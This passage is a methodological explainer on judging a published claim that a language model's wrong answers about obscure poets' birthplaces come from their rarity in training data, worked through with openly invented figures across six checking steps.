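Influence scores alone can't show that frequency causes a model's behaviour, so influence methods are most useful for suggesting what else to count. If the documents ranked most influential for an answer about a poet's birthplace are about the poet's family, the analyst can count those documents and then remove them from the training data in an experiment.

### Judging a published attribution

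Suppose researchers claim that an open model gives wrong birthplaces for obscure poets because those poets rarely appear in its training data. The model gave the correct birthplace for 72% of 300 poets who each appear in more than 1,000 documents, and for 30% of 300 poets who each appear in fewer than 50. These figures are invented.

1. Check that the corpus matches the model. The study counted pretraining documents but tested the finished assistant. On the same questions, the base model scores 70% and 34%, so the gap is 36 points rather than 42. Post-training may account for the rest.
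2. Check the counts. Of 100 matches read from each group, 85 are correct for the common poets and 40 for the rare ones. The rare poets are even rarer than reported, so the two groups are still far apart.
3. Test for difficulty and guessing. With a biography to read, the model gets 97% and 96% right, so the questions are about equally clear. But a tiny model that has learned very few birthplaces gets 20% and 6% right, which suggests that the common poets' birthplaces are easier to guess. Dropping the questions it got right reduces the gap to 33 points.
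4. Compare equally famous poets. Only 120 poets in each group have a match with similar page views. Between these, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12.
5. Look for an experiment. The study has none. Nadkarni and colleagues' results make it likely that documents with both names help, but they don't show how much for these poets.
6. Rewrite the claim to fit the evidence. The model is much less accurate on rarely mentioned poets, and frequency probably explains part of the gap. The best estimate is about 15 points, but anything from 3 to 27 is plausible, and fame that page views don't capture could explain some of that. The study gives no good reason to say that any particular poet's birthplace was wrong because the poet was rare.
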